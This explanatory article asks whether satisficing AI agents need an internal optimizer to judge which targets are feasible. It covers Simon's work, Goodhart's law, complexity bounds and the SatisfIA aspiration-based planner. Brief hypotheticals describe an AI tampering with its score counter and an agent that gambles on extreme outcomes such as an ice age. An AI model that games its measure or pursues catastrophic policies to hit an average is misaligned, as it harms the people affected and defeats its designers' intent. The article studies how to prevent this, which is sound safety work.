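# Do satisficing agents need an internal optimizer to know what is feasible?

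## What satisficing, maximizing and feasibility mean

To satisfice is to set a standard beforehand and take an option that meets it, without looking for the best one. The economist Herbert Simon coined the word in the 1950s from "satisfy" and "suffice" to describe how people and firms actually choose. Decades later, some AI safety researchers took up the idea in the hope that a machine with a limited target will be less dangerous than one that pursues the highest score it can get.

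When a machine has a limited target, either the machine or its designer has to know whether the target can be reached. One obvious way to find out is to compute the best achievable result, which is the calculation that a limited target seemed to make unnecessary.

### Simon's original account

Economists in the mid-1950s commonly assumed that a chooser knows the alternatives, can rank every outcome and can calculate which alternative comes out highest. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon objected that there was no evidence that people can or do carry out these computations in any complex choice. He proposed a pay-off with only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. For example, someone selling a house might regard any offer of $15,000 or more as satisfactory. Psychologists call that threshold the aspiration level. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller takes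 the first that reaches it.

Simon anticipated the objection that a seller who is happy with $16,000 would still prefer $25,000. One of his answers was that the seller may never have both offers at the same time. A seller who has to accept or refuse today's bid before seeing tomorrow's cannot compare them.

The saving in computation can be very large. Simon tried his procedure on two middle-game chess positions, looking for a "good" move rather than the best one, which the standard theory requires. Sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations, but he needed to examine fewer than 100. The experiment was rough, and the method works only if a player can recognise a good share of the winning positions as won.

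Simon found the same distinction in linear programming, the mathematics of planning under limits such as a fixed supply of steel or labour. Planners already distinguished between testing whether a plan is feasible, meaning that it breaks none of the limits, and finding the feasible plan with the highest pay-off. Simon pointed out that a required pay-off is one more inequality on the list of limits. Once a plan satisfies the whole list, the planner doesn't need to know whether a better one exists. Simon added the condition that the planner can set the required pay-off "reasonably".

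Meeting that condition takes a good deal of calculation. In an appendix, Simon asked what acceptance price would be fully rational for the house seller, and finding it requires solving a maximization problem. The lowest price the seller should accept today is the expected sale price if they refuse today and set every later acceptance price optimally. Suppose the seller has three days. Each day brings one offer of $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000, all equally likely, and on the last day the seller must take whatever comes. Reaching the last day is worth $15,000 on average, so on day two the seller should refuse anything lower. Reaching day two is therefore worth $16,000 on average, so on day one the seller should hold out for $18,000. The calculation works backward from the last day and uses the whole distribution of future offers. Real sellers don't have that distribution, and Simon expected them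 to start high and adjust as offers came in.

A companion paper from 1956, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*, focused on the environment. Simon imagined an animal that searches for scarce food and can see only a short way. The animal has to find enough food to live but doesn't need the most that the terrain could yield, and Simon concluded that organisms generally get by without optimizing. *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a loose computer version of Simon's model, shows how much better vision and fairly direct movement improve the search.

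Simon wrote in 1957 that people "satisfice because they have not the wits to maximize" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*). Computing the maximum in order to choose a modest target would defeat the purpose, since they lack the ability to do that computation. But Simon's use of the word did not exclude all optimizing. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), he described two ways management scientists cope with limited computing power, and he counted both as satisficing. They can find the optimal decision for a simplified model of the world, or they can keep more of the real world in the model and accept a decision that is good enough. In this broad sense, a firm that solves a crude model exactly and acts on the answer is a satisficer, even though it uses an optimizer internally.

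### Why anyone would want a machine that stops short

The machines that worry safety researchers may well be able to maximize, but the problem is that they would maximize a proxy for what their designers want. A designer wants something complicated, such as a useful factory that harms nobody, and gives the machine a score it can compute, such as the number of units produced. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target.

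Part of the mechanism is statistical. Suppose a thousand plans are equally good, and a proxy scores each one at its true value plus a random error from a bell curve with a standard deviation of one. An agent that picks the top-scoring plan gains nothing real, because it is only picking the plan with the largest error. That error will be about 3.2 on average, or about 4.9 with a million plans. A wider search selects more error, and this selection is called optimization pressure.

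An agent that goes through the plans in random order and accepts the first whose score exceeds the true value by at least 1 has an average error of about 1.5, however long the list. With a target of 3, the average error rises to 3.3, slightly worse than for the agent that took the best of a thousand. So a threshold protects against large errors only if it is low compared with the scores available, which gives a designer a reason to care how high the scores go. The toy model also makes the maximizer look better than it might in practice. Real errors need not follow a bell curve, and a capable machine might find plans that break the link between score and purpose altogether, for instance by tampering with the counter.

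SatisfIA is a research project that designs agents to meet targets instead of maximizing objectives. Its members doubt that anyone can write down an objective that would be safe to maximize, because people disagree about ethics, human values are hard to state formally, and even a good formula might be too complicated for anyone to check that the machine follows it. Their working hypothesis is therefore that a highly capable agent must not maximize any function of the state or history of the world. They allow it to optimize other things, such as how random its own policy is.

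### Three agents that share a name

In *Satisficing* (2009), Bendor, Kumar and Siegel noted that the idea still had no standard formalization. Writers on AI use "satisficing" for at least three decision rules, which can prescribe opposite actions.

A satisficing agent that makes paperclips and has a target of nine might accept any option whose expected number of paperclips is at least nine. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Stuart Armstrong, 2011) uses "satisficer" in this sense. Armstrong's agent is content once it is 90% sure of having made ten paperclips, because 0.9 × 10 = 9.

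A capped maximizer counts every paperclip up to the ninth, gives no credit for further ones, and chooses the option with the highest expected count under that rule. A probability maximizer chooses the option most likely to produce at least nine paperclips.

A reader of Armstrong's essay proposed a gamble for which the rules give different results. It has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of yielding 10¹⁰¹ paperclips and otherwise yields none, so the expected number is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ × 10¹⁰¹ = 10. The table compares the gamble with some less extreme options.

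| Option | Expected number | Expected number, capped at nine | Chance of at least nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine for certain | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Ten with a 90% chance, otherwise none | 9 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10¹⁰¹ with a chance of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, otherwise none | 10 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| Eight for certain | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Nine on a coin flip, otherwise none | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

An agent with a target for the expected number of paperclips accepts the gamble, although it will almost surely end up with nothing. It is equally willing to take nine for certain. The capped maximizer and the probability maximizer both reject the gamble and take the certain nine. If only the last two options are available, the capped maximizer takes the eight paperclips, while the probability maximizer flips the coin because it values eight no more than zero. Neither option meets the expected-number target, so what the agent with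 that target does depends on how its designer handles an unreachable target.

People easily confuse these rules. Another reader of the essay described a choice between 20 paperclips for certain and a 90% chance of an astronomically large number, and was sure that a satisficer would prefer the 20. Under Armstrong's definition, both options meet the threshold, so the agent might pick either.

Only the agent with a threshold on the expected number of paperclips is a satisficer in the strict sense. The capped maximizer and the probability maximizer still maximize, and the cap does not stop them from looking for improvements. Armstrong remarks that an agent with a bounded score might count its finished paperclips obsessively, since one more count could raise its confidence from 99.99% to 99.999%. The strict satisficer can stop once it finds an acceptable option, but the acceptable options may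 include very strange ones.

### States, policies and the range of what is achievable

Most agents face a series of choices in which each one affects the next. The usual mathematical description is a Markov decision process, which consists of states (the situations the agent can be in), the actions available in each state, the probability that a given action leads to each possible next state, and a score for each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

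In the house sale, a state is the day and the current offer, the actions are to accept or to wait, and the score is the sale price. A policy is a rule that gives an action, possibly chosen at random, for every state. Examples are "always take the first offer" and "hold out for $18,000 until the last day".

Two quantities do most of the work. V is the expected total score from a state onward if the agent follows a particular policy. Q is the expected total score if the agent takes one specified action now and follows the policy afterward. When the policy is the best one available, V in any state equals the largest Q among the actions there:

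V*(s) = maxₐ Q*(s, a)

Here s is the state, a is the action, and the asterisk marks the best policy. On day one, with an offer of $15,000, the Q* of accepting is $15,000 and the Q* of waiting is $16,000. V* is therefore $16,000, and the best policy is to wait. Simon's backward calculation applies this formula from the last day to the first.

Before any offer arrives, the achievable maximum is $16,667, the average price under the best policy. The same calculation with "smallest" in place of "largest" gives $13,333, the lowest average the seller could get on purpose. The feasibility interval runs between these two numbers, and a target for the expected price is feasible if at least one policy meets it. An expected price of $17,000 is not feasible, even though a lucky seller may well get $18,000.

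A target of $15,000 is feasible because always taking the first offer brings in $15,000 on average. That policy is a witness, meaning that it shows the target is feasible by reaching it.

### Knowing the best, planning it and doing it

The word "optimizer" covers at least three activities that a designer needs to distinguish. An agent can compute a maximum, a number such as the $16,667. It can find the plan that achieves that maximum, here the list of acceptance prices for each day. And it can carry out the plan. A surveyor might tell the seller that nobody could expect more than $16,667 without saying which prices to hold out for. The seller might also know the optimal prices and still sell to the first bidder out of impatience or friendship.

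In practice, finding V* often also gives the plan, because comparing the Q* of accepting with the Q* of waiting both determines V* and shows which action is better. Still, one can sometimes bound V* without a plan. No offer exceeds $18,000, so no policy can average more than that.

The SatisfIA researchers make a similar distinction in their definitions. They define an optimization algorithm as one that takes a function and returns the location of its highest point, at least approximately. In the terms used above, it returns the plan. A maximizer is an agent that runs such an algorithm on the predicted expected value of an objective (or a similar summary of the predictions) and then outputs the action it finds. An agent that finds the optimal action but does something else is not a maximizer under this definition, although it contains an internal maximizer.

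Their definition requires the agent to hand the function to the algorithm. This requirement is needed because, for any behaviour, someone can invent a function afterward that the behaviour maximizes. If the seller accepts $15,000 on the first day, that maximizes a function that equals one for accepting $15,000 on the first day and zero for everything else. If such a function were enough, every agent would be a maximizer, and the term would not distinguish some agents from others.

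According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Milton Friedman defended economic models in which people behave "as if" they maximized, without claiming that they carry out the calculation. Simon cared about the procedure, including how the search runs and when it stops. Safety gives a practical reason to side with Simon, because two agents that have behaved alike in every test may run different procedures, and the procedure determines what each will do when new options appear.

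Asking whether a satisficing agent needs an internal optimizer therefore combines two questions. The first is whether the agent must maximize at all to know that its target is feasible. The second is whether, if it does maximize, optimization pressure reaches its behaviour. The answers can differ. A seller who computes the $16,667, sees that $15,000 is a modest target and takes the first bid has run a complete maximization and still behaved ordinarily. A paperclip agent that has never computed a maximum will accept the 10⁻¹⁰⁰ gamble if that is the first option it looks at.

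## Which targets require knowing the maximum

An agent can know that its target is feasible without computing the achievable maximum, but this depends largely on how its designer words the target. The target might be a score of at least t, a score of exactly t or within an interval, a fraction of the best achievable score, or an action from the top fraction q of some distribution of actions. Of these, only the fraction of the best achievable score is defined in terms of the maximum.

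### Showing that a score is reachable

A target of "at least t" is feasible if any one policy reaches it, so the agent doesn't need to know the maximum. Taking the first offer brings the house seller at least $15,000 on average, so a target of $15,000 is feasible whether or not another policy would bring in more. The seller might have learned this policy from a neighbour or found it by luck. But the seller does have to estimate the policy's average correctly, because a policy that only seems to reach the target doesn't show that the target is feasible.

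Hitting an exact average can take two policies. Suppose the seller wants to average $15,250. Taking the first offer brings in too little. Another policy is to hold out for $18,000 on day one and accept whatever comes on day two, which averages ⅓ × $18,000 + ⅔ × $15,000 = $16,000. A seller who picks between the two policies at random beforehand, giving the second a probability of ¼, averages exactly $15,250. In general, if one policy averages V_low, at or below t, and another averages V_high, above t, the seller should follow the higher one with probability

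p = (t − V_low) / (V_high − V_low)

Neither policy here is the best one, which averages $16,667. The mixture controls only the average. Any single sale brings in $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000, so the mixture can't guarantee a seller $15,250 from this house.

The same idea works for several scores at once, such as money and time. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) presents planners that aim for a region of acceptable scores. With d scores, a planner needs d + 1 policies whose average scores surround a point in that region. For two scores, three policies form a triangle around the point. The policies don't have to be optimal. If the average scores of randomly chosen policies scatter evenly in all directions around the point, the planner would have to try an average of 2d + 1 policies (three for a single score) before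 some of them surround it.

That assumption suits a target in the middle of the achievable range. If only one policy in a thousand scores above t, finding one by random trial would take about a thousand attempts. As t approaches the maximum, the search for a policy that scores above t becomes a search for a nearly optimal one.

### Showing that a score is out of reach

Proving that no policy reaches a target t requires an upper bound below t, a number that no policy can exceed. A long search that finds nothing isn't proof, because the claim covers every policy.

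One way to get such a bound is to relax the problem by dropping one of its restrictions. The best result without the restriction is at least as high as the best result with it. Suppose the seller could see all three offers before choosing. The highest of the three is $18,000 with probability 19/27, $15,000 with probability 7/27 and $12,000 with probability 1/27, so it averages $17,000. A target of $17,500 is therefore infeasible for the real seller too. This calculation compares three offers but does not search through policies, and the real seller could not carry out the plan behind it, because it requires knowing future offers. The bound also does not rule out every infeasible target. For example, no policy can average $16,800, but showing this requires a tighter bound.

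In linear programming, bounds can come from adding up the limits. Suppose a factory earns 3 on each unit of product A and 2 on each unit of product B. A unit of A uses two units of steel and one of labour, and a unit of B uses one of each. The factory has 100 units of steel and 80 of labour. If it makes x units of A and y of B, the limits are:

2x + y ≤ 100 (steel)
x + y ≤ 80 (labour)

Adding the two lines gives 3x + 2y ≤ 180, which proves that no plan earns more than 180, because the left side is the profit. Other combinations give looser bounds. For example, multiplying the labour limit by three shows only that profit can't exceed 240.

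Finding the combination with the lowest bound is called the dual problem, and in linear programming that bound equals the maximum profit. Here it is 180, which the factory earns by making 20 units of A and 60 of B. Finding the tightest bound therefore means computing the maximum, but a bound of 240 is enough to rule out a profit of 250.

### Targets that move with the options

A target of 90% of the best achievable average is always feasible when scores are positive, because the best policy reaches it. The difficulty is recognizing a policy that is good enough. The seller's best achievable average is $16,667, so the target is $15,000 and taking the first offer meets it, but a seller who doesn't know the maximum can't tell that it does.

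The seller can use an upper bound in place of the maximum. Since no policy averages more than $17,000, a policy that averages $16,000 achieves at least 94% of the maximum. Taking the first offer achieves at least 88%, which isn't enough to show that it meets the 90% target. To show that with this bound, the seller would have to find a policy that averages at least $15,300.

A loose bound therefore makes the agent aim higher than its designer intended. If the seller knew only that no offer exceeds $20,000, a target of 90% of the bound would be $18,000, which no policy can average. An agent that kept searching for such a policy would optimize as hard as a maximizer.

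An agent can aim for the top fraction q of a distribution without knowing the maximum. Such an agent, called a quantilizer, could sample a hundred strategies that ordinary sellers use, rank them by predicted price and pick one of the top ten at random. It doesn't need to find the best possible strategy, which may not be in the sample.

| Target | What shows it is reachable | What shows it is unreachable | Does it require the maximum? |
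|---|---|---|---|
| At least t | A policy that averages t or more | An upper bound below t | No |
| Exactly t, or within an interval | One policy at or below the target and one at or above it, mixed at random | An upper bound below the target, or a lower bound above it | No |
| A fraction of the best | Always reachable if scores are positive | Does not arise | Yes, by definition, but an upper bound can replace it at some cost |
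| Top fraction q of a distribution | Always reachable | Does not arise | No, only samples and a ranking |

### How a feasibility test becomes an optimizer

A standard argument in computer science makes feasibility and optimization look like nearly the same problem. Suppose an agent has a procedure that correctly answers "can t be reached?" for every t, and that the maximum is a whole number from 0 to 1000. To find the maximum, the agent first asks about 500. A yes leaves 501 candidates and a no leaves 500. It then keeps asking about the middle of the remaining range. Ten questions always suffice, because each one halves the candidates, give or take one, and 2¹⁰ = 1024 exceeds the initial 1001.

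If scores need not be whole numbers, the search narrows the range containing the maximum without finding its exact value. Ten questions shrink a $6,000 range to about $6. If the procedure also supplies a witness with every yes, the agent then has an optimal or nearly optimal plan.

Conversely, an agent that knows the maximum can tell whether any target t is reachable by comparing t with the maximum. A designer who gives an agent a fully general feasibility test has therefore given it most of an internal maximizer. Even if the agent only tests its own target, a short loop that runs the test with different targets would turn it into an optimizer.

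The argument requires correct answers for every t, including values just above and just below the maximum. An agent with one modest target needs only one answer, and learning that the target is reachable shows only that the maximum is at least that high. The agent's procedure may not work for other targets. In the factory, making 75 units of B earns 150, so every target up to 150 is reachable, and the crude bound rules out every target above 240. An agent that needs a profit of 150 has no reason to find out which targets between 150 and 240 are reachable.

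### Where easy targets end: Max-3SAT

For some problems, computer scientists know exactly how high a target can be before it becomes hard to reach. In Max-3SAT, the input is a list of clauses, each involving three distinct variables, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to choose truth values that satisfy as many clauses as possible.

If a coin flip sets each variable, a clause fails only when all three of its parts are false, which has probability 1/8. Random values therefore satisfy 7/8 of the clauses on average, or 700 out of 800. Some assignment must satisfy at least the average number, so a target of 700 is feasible for every list of 800 clauses, and an agent can know this without reading the list.

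An agent can also find such an assignment without relying on chance, by setting the variables one at a time. For each variable, it computes the average number of clauses that would be satisfied if the variable were true and if it were false, with the remaining variables still random, and keeps the value with the higher average. The average before each choice is halfway between these two, so choosing the higher one never lowers it. Once every variable is set, the average is the actual number of satisfied clauses, so the agent has satisfied at least 700 without searching for the best assignment.

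Doing noticeably better is harder. Håstad proved in *Some Optimal Inapproximability Results* that for any constant ε above zero, it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas whose clauses can all be satisfied from formulas in which no assignment satisfies more than a fraction 7/8 + ε. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give efficient algorithms for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has an efficient algorithm, a claim written as P ≠ NP.

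Suppose an efficient method satisfied at least 90% of the clauses in every fully satisfiable formula. We could run it on any formula and count the satisfied clauses. A count below 90% would show that the formula is not fully satisfiable, and a higher count would rule out formulas in which no assignment satisfies as many as 89% of the clauses. The method would therefore distinguish these two kinds of formula, which is the problem Håstad proved hard.

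If an agent knows that a formula is satisfiable, it knows that the maximum is all the clauses and that satisfying 90% of them is feasible. But if P ≠ NP, it still has no efficient method that always finds an assignment satisfying 90%. An agent that knows the maximum can therefore tell whether a target is feasible, but may still lack the plan it needs to reach it.

*P-Optimal Algorithms Revisited* contrasts a 1981 result about an absolute target with Håstad's theorem about a relative one. Lieberherr and Specker showed in 1981 that it is NP-hard to decide whether some assignment satisfies a fraction 7/8 + ε of all the clauses. Håstad showed that it is NP-hard to achieve that fraction of the largest number that can be satisfied. At 7/8 itself, the random average meets both targets, because the largest satisfiable number is never more than the total. An agent can therefore reach 7/8 of the maximum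 without knowing the maximum.

Arora (1998) describes the same pattern for many NP-hard problems, where approximate solutions above a certain quality are no easier to compute than optimal ones. But these results are about the worst case, and an agent whose formulas all come from one practical source may never encounter a hard one.

### Modest targets that are still hard

A target far below the best achievable score can still be hard for an agent to reach. Håstad also studied systems of equations in which each variable is 0 or 1 and each equation specifies whether the sum of three variables is even or odd. Random values satisfy half the equations on average. If all the equations can be satisfied at once, Gaussian elimination finds a solution quickly. But if only 99% of them can be, it is NP-hard to guarantee satisfying even 51%.

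The Unique Games Conjecture describes an even larger gap, for constraints between pairs of variables in which the value of one variable determines the value of the other. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes it roughly as the claim that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even if a poor approximation is acceptable. OpenAI released a proof in October 2026. With enough possible values for each variable, it is NP-hard to distinguish a system in which 99% of the constraints can hold from one in which at most 1% can. Assuming P ≠ NP, an agent that wanted to satisfy just 2% of the constraints would therefore have no efficient method that works for every system in which 99% can hold.

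According to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the conjecture implies that, for a wide range of optimization problems, doing even slightly better than a technique called semidefinite relaxation is NP-hard. One example is Max-Cut, the problem of splitting a network's nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. The relaxed version lets each node take a position on a high-dimensional sphere instead of joining one of two groups. An efficient algorithm solves this easier problem, and its answer is an upper bound on the true maximum. Rounding the positions back into two groups then gives a split with about 88% of the maximum number of links. Håstad had shown that guaranteeing more than about 94% is NP-hard. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the new results, includes a direct proof that beating the 88% threshold by any fixed amount is NP-hard,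 which closes the gap.

The Max-Cut method uses an internal maximizer, but it maximizes over positions on a sphere that are not real choices. Vertex Cover, another problem in the catalogue, needs no optimizer for its guarantee. The task is to choose as few nodes as possible so that every link has at least one chosen end. A simple method repeatedly picks a link with no chosen end and chooses both its ends. If it does this 50 times, it has chosen 100 nodes. The 50 links share no nodes, so any solution must contain at least 50 nodes, and the method has used at most twice the minimum. The new results show that guaranteeing any fixed factor below two is NP-hard.

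### Planners that accept any workable plan

Automated planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions, has long distinguished finding any working plan from finding the shortest one. Helmert (2006), in *New Complexity Results for Classical Planning Benchmarks*, compared the two tasks on problems from international planning competitions. In five sets of problems, including ones about deliveries and satellite observations, a planner can quickly find a working plan by achieving one subgoal at a time. For the same problems, deciding whether a plan exists with at most a given number of actions is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check.

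Some problems are no easier when any plan will do. Finding any plan for moving aircraft around a crowded airport without them blocking one another is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. Some airport problems also have only solutions whose length grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Finding any plan for pushing batches of oil products through a pipe network is NP-hard. *On the Complexity of Planning* points out that there is no reason to settle for a long plan if finding the best one is just as hard.

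"Satisficing" has a different meaning in the planning competitions' satisficing track. Taitler, Alford and colleagues (2024), in *The 2023 International Planning Competition*, explain that optimal planners guarantee a minimum-cost plan and satisficing planners do not. A satisficing planner still gets more points for a lower-cost plan. Its score on a solved problem is C*/C, where C is the cost of its plan and C* is the cost of a reference plan, so a plan that costs 12 scores 0.83 if the reference costs 10. The organizers found optimal reference plans for most of the problems. The planner doesn't need to know the optimum, although the judges need it, or something close to it, to compute the score.

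The cost-bounded track described in *An Overview of the International Planning Competition* (Coles, Coles and colleagues, 2019) sets a fixed target by requiring a planner to find a plan whose cost is below a given bound. *Bounded-Cost Search Using Estimates of Uncertainty* (Fickert, Gu and Ruml, 2021) studies the same task, where the aim is to find any plan that costs at most C as fast as possible. A standard approach builds plans step by step and discards a partial plan when its cost so far, plus an optimistic estimate of the remaining cost, exceeds C. Each discard is in effect a proof that no extension of that partial plan is acceptable, and the planner stops when it finds the first acceptable plan.

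The optimistic estimates often come from a relaxation in which actions never undo anything, so a truck that moves is in both its old location and its new one. The minimum cost of a plan in the relaxed problem is never higher than in the real one. But computing this minimum exactly is itself NP-hard in general (Betz and Helmert 2009), so planners usually approximate it. If an approximation is too high, the planner may discard a plan that would have met the bound, and could then report an achievable target as unreachable.

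### Projection methods

Applied mathematicians have methods for finding a point that satisfies many constraints without maximizing an objective. A projection method moves from its current point to the nearest point that satisfies one constraint, then to the nearest point that satisfies the next, and keeps cycling through the constraints.

Suppose a factory makes products A and B, and must make at least 10 units in total but no more than 3 of A. Starting from zero, the nearest plan that meets the first requirement is 5 of A and 5 of B. The nearest plan to that with no more than 3 of A is 3 of A and 5 of B. The total is now too low, so the method moves to 4 and 6, then to 3 and 6, and gradually approaches 3 and 7. A required profit can be added as another constraint, as in Simon's treatment of linear programming.

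When constraints conflict, these methods can return an answer that violates them. Suppose one constraint requires a number between 0 and 1 and another requires one between 3 and 4. A version that averages the two projections settles on 2, which satisfies neither. This result can be used to prove that the target is infeasible, because every number the first constraint allows is below 2 and every number the second allows is above it. But an agent that acts on the output without checking it will pursue this compromise instead of the target it was given.

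Barshad and Censor (2025), in *A new theorem of alternatives leading to sufficient conditions*, study such conflicts in superiorization and cite Simon's satisficing to support the method's reasoning. Superiorization adds small steps between the projections to lower an objective function. For suitable projection methods, the iterations still converge to a feasible point if the added steps shrink fast enough that their total size is finite.

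The added steps often lead to a lower objective value, and a version for linear programs has outperformed the simplex algorithm, a standard optimizer, on large problems. Improvement is not guaranteed, however, and mathematicians have found counterexamples. Barshad and Censor prove conditions under which the final objective value is no higher than without the extra steps, but in general nobody can check those conditions while the algorithm runs. A designer who wants to limit optimization pressure can leave the extra steps out, since the projections find a feasible point without them.

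## Computing the achievable range with a world model

A projection method looks for a plan that meets the target without determining how much more was possible. The SatisfIA project's planner instead starts by computing the highest and lowest average scores that any policy could reach, then aims for a score between them. It therefore contains an internal maximizer, although it usually doesn't carry out the maximizer's plan.

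SatisfIA is a team of about fifteen volunteers led by Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. They want to specify goals as ranges, which they call aspirations. For example, a goal could be to keep global warming between zero and two degrees without a fall in global GDP. Unlike a satisficer's threshold, an aspiration can apply to quantities where more isn't better, such as temperature or a person's weight, so the agent has to avoid overshooting as well as falling short.

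The group whose posts are collected in *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (Heitzig, 2024) began with agents that learn from experience. According to *Aspiration based designs 1 informal introduction*, their difficulties came more from the learning algorithms than from the targets. The group then gave the agent a finished world model and left learning for later. The model is a Markov decision process with finitely many states, and the agent never returns to a state it has left, so every task ends.

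### The highest and lowest totals

In the group's running example, a household robot shops for apples. The household eats 21 apples a week and likes to keep 5 in reserve, so each week it asks for 26 minus the number still in stock. A single trip may miss that number as long as the overshoots and shortfalls average out. The planner's simplest goal is therefore to make the expected total exactly equal to a target E.

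The planner works backward from the end of the task and computes four quantities. Here δ is the change in the number of apples at a step, and s′ is the next state:

V_max(s) = maxₐ Q_max(s, a)

Q_max(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [δ + V_max(s′)]

V_min(s) = minₐ Q_min(s, a)

Q_min(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [δ + V_min(s′)]

The sums run over the possible next states, and both V's are zero once the task is over. The first two formulas gave the house seller's $16,667, and the other two gave the $13,333. The interval from V_min to V_max is the state's feasibility interval. Each action has its own interval, from Q_min to Q_max, which contains every average total the agent can still reach after taking that action.

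The project calculates these extremes partly because doing so takes little compute. The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states, so an agent can't evaluate them one by one, but the backward calculation handles each possible transition only once per pass.

In the worked version of the example, the robot starts at home with no apples. It can stay home, walk to the market, or take the bus. Walking always works. The bus arrives in time with probability 2/3 and otherwise brings the robot home with nothing. The market sells apples in packs of three, and the robot buys either one pack or two.

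The interval at the market is 3 to 6, and walking has the same interval. The bus reaches the market only two times in three, so its interval is 2 to 4. Staying home gives 0. The feasibility interval at the start is therefore 0 to 6, and the planner has computed both the achievable maximum and the plan that attains it, which is to walk and buy two packs.

### Mixing the two extreme policies

Suppose the household asks for 2.5 apples on average. The robot could randomize between the two extreme policies, using the mixing formula that gave the house seller an average of $15,250. It would walk and buy two packs with probability 2.5/6 = 5/12 and otherwise stay home, for an average of exactly 2.5 apples.

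This method works for every target in the interval, and no policy can meet a target outside it, so the feasibility interval is exactly the set of achievable averages. But running an agent this way can be disastrous. If the task is to restore the pre-industrial climate and the score is the global mean temperature, the agent might choose randomly between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect, with probabilities set so that the average meets the target. This danger isn't apparent in the apple trip because neither six apples nor none would hurt anyone.

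An agent could also choose randomly at each step between the action with the largest Q_max and the one with the smallest Q_min. Some fixed probability gives the right average (about 0.54 for the apple trip). Over a long task, the highs and lows might partly cancel and leave a moderate total. But every action would still be extreme, and the group saw no practical way to compute the right probability in general.

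### How the planner chooses

The actual algorithm tries to stay near the target at every step. In state s, with target E(s), it does the following:

1. For each action a, it sets an action target E(s, a), the number in that action's interval that lies closest to E(s). If E(s) is inside the interval, the action target equals E(s). Otherwise the algorithm clips it to the nearer end.
2. It picks an under-achieving action a⁻, whose action target is at most E(s), and an over-achieving action a⁺, whose action target is at least E(s).
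3. It takes a⁺ with probability p = [E(s) − E(s, a⁻)] / [E(s, a⁺) − E(s, a⁻)], and a⁻ otherwise. If both action targets equal E(s), any probability will do.
4. It observes the next state s′ and rescales the target. If the action target lay a fraction λ of the way up the action's interval, the new target lies the same fraction λ of the way up the interval of s′.

Step 2 always succeeds when E(s) is feasible, because some action reaches V_max(s) and some action reaches V_min(s). For the household's 2.5 apples, step 1 gives the following action targets.

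| Action | Lowest average | Highest average | Action target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Take the bus | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the robot picks staying home as the under-achieving action and walking as the over-achieving one. Then p = 2.5/3 = 5/6, so it can roll a die and walk unless it rolls a six. If it walks, its target at the market is 3, the bottom of the market's interval, and it buys one pack. It ends up with three apples five times in six and with none otherwise.

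If the robot picks the bus as the over-achieving action instead, the action target already equals 2.5, so p = 1 and the robot takes the bus for certain. The target is a quarter of the way up the bus's interval, since (2.5 − 2)/(4 − 2) = 1/4. If the bus is late, the new target is 0. At the market, it is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, or 3.75. Buying one pack falls short of 3.75 and buying two exceeds it, so the robot buys two with probability 0.75/3 = 1/4.

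| Method | No apples | Three apples | Six apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix the two extreme policies | 7/12 | 0 | 5/12 |
| Planner, home or walk | 1/6 | 5/6 | 0 |
| Planner, bus | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

Every row averages 2.5. The bus trip involves no die roll at home, but its results vary more than those of the second method, because the robot must sometimes buy six apples to make up for late buses. So an action that matches the target exactly does not always give the steadiest result.

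### Why the average comes out right

The planner's guarantee is that if the world model predicts the transition probabilities correctly, and the starting target lies in the starting state's feasibility interval, then the expected total equals the target. The proof runs backward from the end of the task. Once the task is over, the remaining total and the remaining target are both zero. Now suppose the method hits its target on average from every later state. After taking action a, the expected total is

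Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [δ + (1 − λ) V_min(s′) + λ V_max(s′)]

Because λ is the same for every next state, this sum equals (1 − λ) Q_min(s, a) + λ Q_max(s, a), which is the action target by the definition of λ. Step 3 then mixes two action targets so that their average is E(s).

On the bus, for example, the robot aims for 3.75 with probability 2/3 and for 0 with probability 1/3, which averages 2.5. The planner never subtracts from its target the apples it has just collected. The Q interval includes those apples and the next state's V interval doesn't, so rescaling the target from the first interval to the second accounts for them.

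The guarantee covers only the average, so it holds equally for the method that risks an ice age. It also depends on computed extremes, which can be wrong if the world model is imperfect.

### Where maximizing comes back

If the action target is clipped to the top of the action's interval, λ is 1 and remains 1 in every later state, so the agent must take the maximizing action at every step until the task is over. If the target is clipped to the bottom, the agent becomes a minimizer in the same way. For example, the robot that walked to the market with a target of 3 was minimizing when it bought one pack.

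Suppose the robot can also go to a corner shop that has two apples left and buy none, one or both. For a target of 2.5, the action target is 2 for the shop and 3 for walking, so a robot that mixes these two options goes to the shop half the time. There it has to buy both apples, exactly as a maximizer would. Whenever the target falls in the gap between two actions' intervals, an agent that mixes them either takes the action with the lower interval and then maximizes, or takes the one with the higher interval and then minimizes.

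Buying two apples is harmless, but in a richer world the top of the interval might depend on an action that no designer anticipated. An agent with a modest overall target could still reach a state where it has to take that action.

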